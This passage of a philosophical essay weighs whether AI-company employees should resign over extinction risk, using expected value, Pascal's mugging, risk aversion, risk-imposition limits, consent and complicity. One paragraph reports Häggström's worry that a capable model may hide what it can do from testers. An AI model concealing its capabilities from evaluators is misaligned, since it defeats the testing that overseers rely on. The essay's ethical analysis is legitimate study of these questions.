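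The size of *f* can also depend on why *p* is high. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen divides the possibilities into those where catastrophe happens whatever a person does, those where it doesn't happen whatever they do, and those where their act decides whether it happens. Only the last kind gives them a reason to act. Someone can become much more confident that catastrophe will happen while the probability that their act decides it shrinks.

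For example, suppose an employee has a credence of 10% and thinks that in every scenario where catastrophe is coming, better policy could still prevent it. Their resignation has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping any such scenario, so it saves 800 lives in expectation. A year later they learn that alignment is much harder than they had thought and that several governments are racing to build superintelligence. Their credence rises to 90%. But now they think that in 88 of those 90 percentage points nothing anyone does will help, and only the other two are still open to influence. Quitting is now worth

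0.02 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 160 lives

The employee's confidence that AI could kill many people has risen from 10% to 90%, but the benefit of quitting has fallen by four-fifths. If the downsides of quitting are as bad as 540 deaths, quitting was worthwhile at 10% confidence but no longer is at 90%.

Other evidence can raise both *p* and *f*. If an employee's credence goes up because managers are about to skip a safety test, and the employee is one of the few people who could stop them, both changes strengthen the case for acting. Similarly, a voter has less reason to vote after becoming sure that the worse candidate will win by a landslide, but more reason after learning that the worse candidate has just caught up. An employee whose credence has risen should therefore ask what raised it before deciding to do something more drastic.

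### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

These calculations all multiply a very small marginal effect by a very large loss, and some philosophers distrust that kind of reasoning altogether. Bostrom (2009) illustrates why in *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue about a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a large payment the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal sensibly replies that the bigger promise is less believable.

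The mugger then says that he has magic powers and can provide any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands the wallet over.

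Wilkinson uses *fanaticism* for the general principle behind Pascal's choice. Under this principle, however small a probability is and however good a guaranteed outcome is, some prize is large enough to make the small chance of it better than the guarantee. Most people think this is absurd. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, regardless of what is at stake. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day. Condorcet's threshold was 1 in 144,768. Monton's is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably differ.

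Kosonen points out that the result of ignoring tiny probabilities depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The probability of an existential catastrophe between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the probability for any other hour. Someone who ignored each of these would ignore a large risk. They would also have to say that a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is no better than no ticket.

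Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that it is absurd, since people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

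*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large and its probability only 0.1% lower, so each seems worth making. The person dies that night after making 50,000 swaps, which left less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

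Beckstead and Thomas call someone who takes every swap *reckless*, which is roughly what Wilkinson means by fanatical, and someone who refuses even one *timid*. A timid person has to say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a 0.1% lower chance of winning it. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

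Timidity also has the strange implication that whether it is worth taking a chance to save lives on Earth could depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies that nobody here can affect. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that recklessness would have people constantly pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible.

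### Is quitting over a 10% risk Pascalian?

A catastrophe with a probability of 10% is far more likely than the mugger having magic powers. But the case for quitting depends on how much quitting would change that probability. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about a donor who has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction, even though extinction itself may be quite likely. An employee with a credence of 10% and an *f* of one in a million has a 1-in-10-million chance of preventing catastrophe by quitting. Buffon and Condorcet would have told them to ignore a chance that small, but it is above Monton's threshold.

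Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) illustrates this worry with an updated version of Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger wants a stranger in a quiet pub to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on claims of magic. If expected value calculations like this can oblige someone to buy a stranger a drink, an employee might reasonably distrust them as a guide to giving up a career.

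On the other side, EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such risks to voting, which hardly anyone considers Pascalian even though one vote almost never decides an election. Greaves and MacAskill compare this work to wearing a seatbelt, which also guards against something very unlikely. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds. That seems right, because putting on a seatbelt takes a few seconds and voting takes perhaps an hour, whereas Coxon gave up a career in the industry and a large amount of equity.

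Kosonen's main reply is that a group can fail to prevent a disaster if each member ignores tiny chances. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although it would almost certainly have missed if they had all tried. AI employees could make the same mistake. Suppose 1,300 of them, about as many as signed the July letter, each had a 1-in-10-million chance of preventing catastrophe by quitting, and that these chances simply add up. Together they would have about 1 chance in 7,700, which is above Buffon's threshold, so by his standard the group should act even though each member should ignore their own chance.

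A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper objects that an individual doesn't choose for the group, and so has no reason to consider the group's chance if their own choice won't affect what others do. This is a good objection, but it is a problem only for people who discount small probabilities. Someone who uses ordinary expected value doesn't need to consider the group's chance, because if 1,300 people each save 800 lives in expectation, together they save about a million in expectation.

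The answer also depends on how someone discounts small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas construct a more careful version, *tail discounting*, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the probability of anything at least as bad, or at least as good, is below a threshold. Extinction with a probability of 10% isn't extreme, so a change in its probability matters even if the change is only 1 in 10 million. The employee's calculation therefore holds under tail discounting, but it fails if they instead discount unlikely states of the world, including the one in which their resignation decides the outcome.

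Monton also points out that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, while a person lives only once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so taking long shots eventually leads to good results if everyone does it. This reply applies better to charities than to AI employees, because donors who back a thousand unrelated long shots can expect some to succeed, whereas if a thousand employees resign over the same catastrophe and it still happens, all their resignations will have failed to prevent it.

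None of this makes 1 in 10 million too small to act on. The probability Pascal grants the mugger is suspect because he has no evidence for it, not because it is small. An employee's *f* can also lack evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence usually isn't fine-grained enough to give definite probabilities for very unlikely outcomes, and that this sometimes justifies rounding them down to zero. An employee who can describe how a resignation might change something, such as a regulator who has asked for testimony or a project that depends on their skills, has some basis for an estimate. One who picked one in a million because it sounds modest may not even know whether *f* is positive, and shouldn't give up much for the 800 lives that guess implies.

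Rounding small chances of making a difference down to zero also weakens the case for staying. An employee who stays because their safety work might prevent catastrophe is also relying on a small marginal effect, usually with no better evidence than someone who resigns. Anyone who dismisses Coxon's resignation as Pascalian should be just as sceptical of a colleague who stays for that reason.

### Does risk aversion favour acting?

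Expected value treats a 50% chance of saving two people as equal to saving one for certain, but many people would rather save the one. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this preference by giving extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. The theory doesn't prevent fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas show, because a large enough prize can still make up for any reduction in the weight of its probability. But it does change the calculation of whether to quit.

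In a simple version there are two outcomes, extinction, worth nothing, and survival, worth *L*. A person who is neutral about risk values their situation at (1 − *p*) × *L*. Buchak's theory replaces the probability of survival with a function of it, and for someone averse to risk this could be its square, giving (1 − *p*)² × *L*. A small rise in the probability of survival is then worth 2 × (1 − *p*) times its ordinary value. With *f* at one in a million as before:

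| Credence in extinction | Lives saved by quitting, risk-neutral | Value of quitting in lives, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 158 |
| 10% | 800 | 1,440 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 7,200 | 1,440 |

At low credences, quitting is like buying insurance, which a risk-averse person will pay extra for. At 90%, survival is unlikely, so quitting is more like buying a lottery ticket, which the same person will pay less for. With other functions the crossover comes at a credence other than 50%, but the pattern is similar. So even if *f* stays fixed, a risk-averse employee can have less reason to act at 90% than at 50%.

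Another common appeal to caution is that a resignation will almost certainly achieve nothing and might even backfire, so it is safer to do some definite good elsewhere. Greaves and colleagues call this *difference-making risk aversion*, because it concerns the good that the person does rather than how things turn out for everyone. If we represent this aversion by squaring the probability of making a difference, then at a credence of 10% the employee's 1 in 10 million chance becomes 1 in 100 trillion, and the value of quitting falls from 800 lives to 0.00008.

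Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with real concern for other people. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two people for certain but does a little harm. Each risky project saves either four people or nobody, and if both are attempted, exactly one will succeed. If Rio and Renzo are both averse to achieving nothing, they both choose the safe project, and together they save four people and do some harm. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four people for certain and done no harm.

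For a similar reason, the employee should count the possibility of backfiring only as lowering the average amount of risk a resignation removes. Suppose a resignation is equally likely to remove three millionths of the risk or to add one millionth. On average it removes one millionth, so humanity's chance of survival is the same as if the resignation were certain to remove one millionth. Someone averse to the risk of extinction has no reason to treat these two resignations differently, although someone who dreads being personally responsible for harm might.

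Some philosophers think people should not be risk averse in decisions like this. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be averse to risk on their own behalf but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that if people looked at a long series of their decisions together, nearly everyone would prefer to have maximised expected value every time. Zhao's argument is less convincing for extinction, because there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss.

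A risk-averse employee should be averse to the risk that everyone faces. At the credences most insiders report, this aversion somewhat strengthens the case for acting, as long as *f* is positive. It gives the employee no reason to prefer staying just because resigning would probably change nothing.

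## How much risk it is permissible to impose on others

Whether a project is wrong depends on how much risk it adds, what people get in return and whether they agreed to the risk. What an employee should do depends partly on what they can change, so someone who decides that resigning would achieve almost nothing can still think that their company should stop the project. A company might be wrong to take a 1% risk with everyone's lives even if nobody on its staff could stop it.

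Building superintelligence is a case of *risk imposition*, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. People have proposed very different numbers for how much risk it is permissible to impose.

### Proposed limits

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to open and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would say no. But people can't insist on zero risk, because even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Häggström wouldn't object to an AI release with a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, so he thinks the limit on acceptable risk lies somewhere above that.

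In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's *Faust parameter* in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström later described the 2% as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson saw no good reason to halt AI development. That is a broader claim, because Aaronson's figure was the risk he might accept in exchange for knowledge, without counting other benefits such as cures or wealth.

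Aaronson's 2% was a limit on acceptable risk, though some readers took it for an estimate of the actual danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrected them and then gave an estimate. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity perhaps higher. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution. A commenter on the first post, who thought nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30%, could accept Aaronson's limit and still want to stop.

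Bengio's limit is lower. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a 1% chance of extinction, or even of something less radical such as the destruction of democracies, is "not acceptable" because the outcome would be so bad. This leaves open whether a smaller chance would be acceptable.

A far smaller limit comes from the atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air, and J. Robert Oppenheimer raised the concern with his superior, Arthur Compton. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been above roughly three in a million, and that it was slightly below. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

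Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations and led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered it differently. He said in a 1991 interview that he had quickly found the reaction incredibly unlikely, that a colleague's better calculations then settled the matter, and that Compton never saw either man's work. Horgan prints the interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and adds that Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe said there had never been a three-in-a-million chance, because ignition was impossible. The scientists' own 1946 report gave strong physical reasons against a chain reaction, but it was slightly less final and ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

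Horgan also gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's three in a million. PC Gamer repeats Horgan's lower figure in a story about the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a system before they release it. Bethe said that he and his colleagues went ahead because they thought the chance was zero. Buck's figure is at most evidence of what Compton thought a responsible person could tolerate. Buck also reports him saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the risk at all.

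Nuclear regulators have had to set limits on the risk from power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that a nearby plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's ordinary risk of dying in an accident. Its engineers aim to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. British regulators, in a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, treated a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death as the most any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

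| Limit | Bad outcome | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, perhaps 2% | Existential catastrophe | A single bargain, in exchange for knowledge |
| Bengio, below 1% | Extinction or a lesser catastrophe | Unspecified |
| Compton according to Buck, 3 in a million | Destruction of the Earth | One bomb test |
| US reactor guideline, 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the core | One reactor for one year |
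| British ceiling, 1 in 10,000 | Death of a given member of the public | One year |

The British ceiling is the easiest to compare with AI insiders' estimates, because extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. Hubinger's estimate, at about 1% a year, is a hundred times the ceiling, and Axios reported that some people give far higher odds. The comparison is a little unfair because engineers calculate reactor risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while Hubinger's number is a personal judgement.

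That difference also makes any limit for AI hard to enforce. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, but he thinks their tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may hide what it can do, and testing a model exposes the testers to it. If he is right, a company that announces a limit of 2%, or of three in a million, can't tell whether it is keeping to it.

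### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk from each release allows a much higher total risk as releases accumulate. Häggström warns that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release has an independent chance *p* of causing extinction, humanity survives *n* releases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% each, the probability of survival first drops below 50% at the 35th release, when it is 49.3%.

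| Risk per release | Chance of extinction after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 3 in a million | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases down to 2%, each release would have to carry a risk below about 0.06%. The total is the same whether one company makes all 35 releases or five companies make seven each, so the five could together exceed 2% even if each stayed within its own limit.

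The same arithmetic applies to nuclear reactors. About 400 are running worldwide, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year means one damaged core about every 25 years on average.

The 51% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a certain training method keeps models under control. If the method works, all 35 releases are safe, and if it doesn't, the first one is fatal. The total risk is then 2%, and surviving the first release shows that the rest are safe. Real releases probably fall between these extremes. Successive models share methods, so one safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe. But each new model is also more capable than the last, and a method that controls one model may fail on a more capable one.

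### Lives that AI might save

The taxi passengers would have gained only five minutes, but if they had been driving a dying child to hospital, they might well have told the driver to jump. Refusing a risk can also do harm. Aaronson gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, which he blames for decades of extra dependence on fossil fuels.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most ambitious case of this kind. He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure.

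His simplest calculation counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and that is still over three times the 10% that alarmed so many people in September.

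Bostrom doesn't recommend a 97% gamble. The calculation allows only two options, launching now or never, and most of his paper concerns how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the basic version of his model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the chance with it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. So if the risk starts at 50%, people should wait about nine years. If it starts at 10%, they should launch at once.

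This overstates the harm of short delays. A yearly death rate of 1/40 is 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today are not close to death and will live most of their 40 years. Using the real death rate lowers the stopping point from 19% to about 6%, rising slowly as people age. Starting from 10%, they should then wait roughly four years instead of launching immediately.

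Among many other refinements, Bostrom accounts for risk aversion, noting that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. With the degree of aversion he takes from health economics, the 97% falls only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is such a large gain. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by pushing the work into secret or military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

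In a footnote, he writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The calculation that justifies a 96% risk of killing everyone therefore also justifies killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call that permissible. A defender can reply that picking out victims is worse than running a risk that everyone shares equally. That seems true, but the reason is fairness, which life expectancy doesn't measure. In one respect, though, the shared risk is worse, because if it goes badly, no one survives to have children.

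In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes this omission. Bostrom spent much of his career arguing for the importance of future generations, but his paper leaves them for later work, which Häggström points out may never come if someone acts on the paper first. Häggström also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He expects the average person to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a shot at living to 1,000. He may be right, but he cites no survey, and a healthy 30-year-old would presumably answer differently from someone with terminal cancer. Bostrom makes a similar point: people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable.

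Counting future people changes the answer enormously. If we use Bostrom's older estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a year's delay that results in 62 million deaths is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 160 million. On that view, almost any delay that makes AI safer is justified, unless waiting exposes humanity to other extinction risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those risks against the danger from AI, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, suppose that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, that a successful superintelligence would remove them, and that safety work again removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting then makes sense until AI risk falls to about 1%.

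Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should. An older executive who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a personal reason to launch early, even if they own no shares in the company.

### Rights and consent

The patient in Bostrom's analogy can decide whether to have the operation. Superintelligence would put all eight billion people at risk, and they disagree about whether to take that risk, but a few companies are already preparing to go ahead without asking them. Häggström remarks that even the reckless taxi driver asked first.

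Theories of rights give little guidance about risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If every chance counts, nobody may drive a car, but if only actual harm counts, people may gamble with others' lives as long as nobody is harmed. A cut-off between the two looks arbitrary, and the idea of a right doesn't determine where it should be. Nozick also considered allowing people to take risks if they compensate anyone they harm. Compensation works for broken windows but less well for deaths, and it would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

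In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a man who flips his light switch, as he does every evening, and through a series of events nobody could have foreseen sends a flash of electricity into the house next door, burning his neighbour. Thomson thinks he has infringed the neighbour's right not to be harmed, though he isn't to blame. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and hits an empty chamber has done something terrible, even though the stranger wakes up unharmed. So whether a risk is permissible can't depend only on how things turn out. If AI companies take a 10% risk of killing everyone and nobody dies, that won't show they were entitled to take it.

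Medicine deals with risk by asking for informed consent, but Häggström explains why this is hard to extend to whole populations. If each person has a veto, one objector can stop any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that made the world rich would have been impossible. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers it misleading to speak of informed consent. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electricity or the car on the world. Nobody did, and few people now wish someone had stopped them, but none of those inventions had a serious chance of killing everyone.

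A veto is also biased towards leaving things as they are. If a healthy person blocked superintelligence because it might kill them, a dying person would have no veto over the resulting delay, even if it was certain to kill them.

Simple cost-benefit analysis has the opposite fault. Suppose a factory's fumes give one neighbour a 10% chance of death and save two million customers a dollar each. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $1 million and the benefit is $2 million, so by this analysis the factory should carry on. But adding up gains and losses ignores who receives them, and here the neighbour bears the risk, gets none of the benefit and never agreed to it.

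Hansson's own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), avoids both faults. Everyone starts with a right not to have others put them at risk, but a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving passes this test because drivers endanger one another but all of them get to drive. The factory fails because its neighbour bears the risk while other people get the savings. It might pass if it paid the neighbour enough, or if the neighbour could expect similar benefits from other people's factories.

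Extinction would kill the AI companies' shareholders too, so the worst risk of AI development is shared very evenly. The gains are shared much less evenly, and nothing guarantees a farmer in Malawi any part of the 1,400 years. People outside the companies also have almost no say in how much risk the companies take. A project could meet Hansson's standard by giving the public a real share of the benefits and a real vote. Häggström suggests something close to such a vote, in which a solid majority of the world's population would have to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A majority can still impose a terrible risk on a minority, and nobody knows how to hold a vote like this. But a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds favour it, and Bostrom's argument, even if all its numbers are correct, shows only that the odds favour taking the risk. A company that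 imposes a 10% risk on people who have had no chance to refuse is doing wrong on nearly any view that gives consent some weight.

### Two skiers

An absolute moral constraint would forbid killing an innocent person, no matter how many others the killing would save. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith ask what someone who accepts such a constraint should do when they aren't sure who is innocent.

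A skier heading down a slope is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is legitimate defence if he means to kill them, but if he has no idea what he is about to do, he is innocent, and the constraint against killing innocent people forbids it. An observer with a rifle thinks the skier probably means to kill them but can't be certain.

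A rule against shooting if there is any chance that the skier is innocent would rule out defending anyone, because there is always some chance. The same rule would prevent courts from ever punishing anyone. The natural alternative is a threshold. If shooting is permissible when the chance of innocence is below 5%, and the chance for this skier is 4%, the observer may shoot.

If a second skier on another slope is threatening ten other people, and he also has a 4% chance of being innocent, the observer may shoot him too. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is over the threshold. So the observer may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith think a moral theory shouldn't have this implication, and they count it as an objection to absolute constraints.

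Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the problem comes from adding the two risks together, which a believer in constraints should not do because constraints protect individuals. Each skier can complain if the observer shoots him on weak evidence, but neither can complain about the combined 7.8%, because neither faces it. If the evidence against each man is good enough, the observer may shoot both.

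This is a good answer for two skiers, but it doesn't help AI companies. If two companies each release a model with a 2% risk of extinction, the same eight billion people face both risks. Each person then has about a 4% chance of dying and can complain about the combined risk.

Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* (2018) and related papers apply decision theory to the ethics of constraints, weighting how wrong an act might be by how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 100 people die. Shooting a skier who has a 4% chance of being innocent is then as bad, in expectation, as letting four people die, and it saves ten. Shooting both skiers is as bad as letting eight die, and it saves twenty. The puzzle disappears because if it is right to shoot one, it is right to shoot both, and if it is wrong to shoot one, it is wrong to shoot both. However, the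 constraint is no longer absolute, since saving enough lives can outweigh it, so a strict absolutist will say that Lazar has changed the subject.

This means that no fixed percentage of risk can be right for every AI release. Each release has to bring enough benefit to justify its own risk, and a company planning a series of releases should judge the series as a whole, because all of the danger still lies ahead. The standard should also get stricter as earlier releases bring benefits, because people then have more to lose. For people who expect to live another 40 years, a 2% chance of death takes about ten months off their remaining life on average. If an earlier release has already raised those 40 years to 1,400, the same 2% takes off 28 years.

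## Whether to quit

It may seem obvious that nobody should work for a company that wrongly puts everyone's life at risk. Spelled out, the argument for quitting has four premises:

1. The company's project wrongly exposes other people to a risk of death.
2. The employee's work contributes to that project.
3. People should not contribute to a wrong this serious.
4. Nothing about the employee's situation outweighs that.

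If all four are true, the employee should stop contributing. For most staff that means resigning, though someone who trains models might be able to move to a team that doesn't train them.

An employee's estimate of the chance that AI will kill many people matters mostly for judging whether the company is doing wrong. Someone could accept or reject the argument for quitting whether they put that chance at 2% or 50%.

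### Is the company doing wrong?

Carlsmith (2025) bluntly criticized AI companies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the post announcing that he was joining one. He gave a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment. He didn't think that cures and economic growth justified building superintelligence given what anyone now knows about safety. He thought the only viable reason to try was that someone else would build it anyway.

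Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with Anthropic in the race and would be 12% without it. The company then makes everyone slightly safer, even if its own model is the one that kills them. Nobody consented to either risk, but the company has no option that removes both. If the risk without Anthropic would instead be 8%, the company is adding two percentage points, and people outside it have a serious complaint. Carlsmith guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, though he adds that the comparison has to include what its staff would do instead.

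Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes a more ambitious view that many AI researchers hold. They expect the first AI that can really improve itself to pull far ahead of the others and stop every competing project. Anyone who might be able to build a safe one would then have a duty to build it first. But this argument supports only a company that can make a superintelligence safe, and Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan for that yet. A defender can still say that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to find one in time.

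In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains how he lost faith in comparisons like this. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left in late August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later its people came to think that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable. He believes that the company has accelerated the race, including in China, where developers train models on its models' outputs. He also credits it with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

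His best point is that if Anthropic's main justification is that its rivals are worse, its staff have a motive to go on thinking badly of them. Zarkesh found his own work harder to defend as other companies came to share Anthropic's worries. Coxon had noticed the same distrust of rivals, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

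If the staff of three companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong. So an employee who stays because they think their company is the most careful should have evidence that an outsider could check, such as a dangerous model that their company held back when a rival released a similar one.

### What makes someone complicit

If the company is doing wrong, an employee who fixes one part of a training pipeline might say that their contribution is too small to matter. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz considers a similar excuse. In February 1945, hundreds of Allied bombers set fire to Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. No single crew made much difference, and the firestorm was already burning when many crews dropped their bombs. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for the bombing, because anyone who intentionally does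 their share of a joint wrong is complicit in it, however little that share changes the result.

By Kutz's test, nearly everyone who trains models at an AI company takes part in what the company does. They don't intend any deaths, so they take part in risking other people's lives rather than in deliberate killing. But the test alone doesn't distinguish the researcher who designs a training run from the buyer who orders the chips for it.

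In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that complicity requires a causal contribution, though it is enough if the wrong would have depended on that contribution in some realistic course of events. They say the blame a person deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how central their contribution is, how freely they act, and what they know or should know. Sharing the wrongdoers' purpose adds to the blame.

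Coxon's old job, pretraining, scores high on almost all of these. The work directly makes the next model more capable, the people who do it chose it and could easily find other jobs, and since September none of them can say they haven't heard the warnings. According to Outlook India, Coxon thinks people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, while employees at OpenAI haven't fully recognised them. If he is right, working on the same training run is more blameworthy at Anthropic, and any company that hires people because they worry about AI will have staff with less excuse for building it.

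Safety researchers don't share the aim of racing and intend their work to lower the risk, but it can still help the race. Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback while he led alignment work at OpenAI (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers so that it does more of what they want. OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Safety staff also improve the company's reputation. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would lead people to trust it more than they should, and he listed his disagreements with it partly for that reason.

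Lepora and Goodin don't think complicity is always wrong on balance. One of their cases is the camps where over a million people took refuge after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Many of the killers had fled there too, and controlled the camps and lived off the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew late that year, while other sections stayed into 1995 to treat the sick. The doctors who stayed helped the killers to some extent, but may still have been right to stay.

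Carlsmith takes a similar view of AI companies. He thinks someone can rightly work for an organisation that does more harm than good, provided that their own work does good, and he gives Hubinger's work at Anthropic as an example that seems right to him. But he warns that, as a first approximation, anyone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing. A safety researcher therefore needs a specific reason to think that they are an exception, and they have less direct evidence of the good they do than the doctors in the camps, who could count their patients.

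### If someone else will take the job

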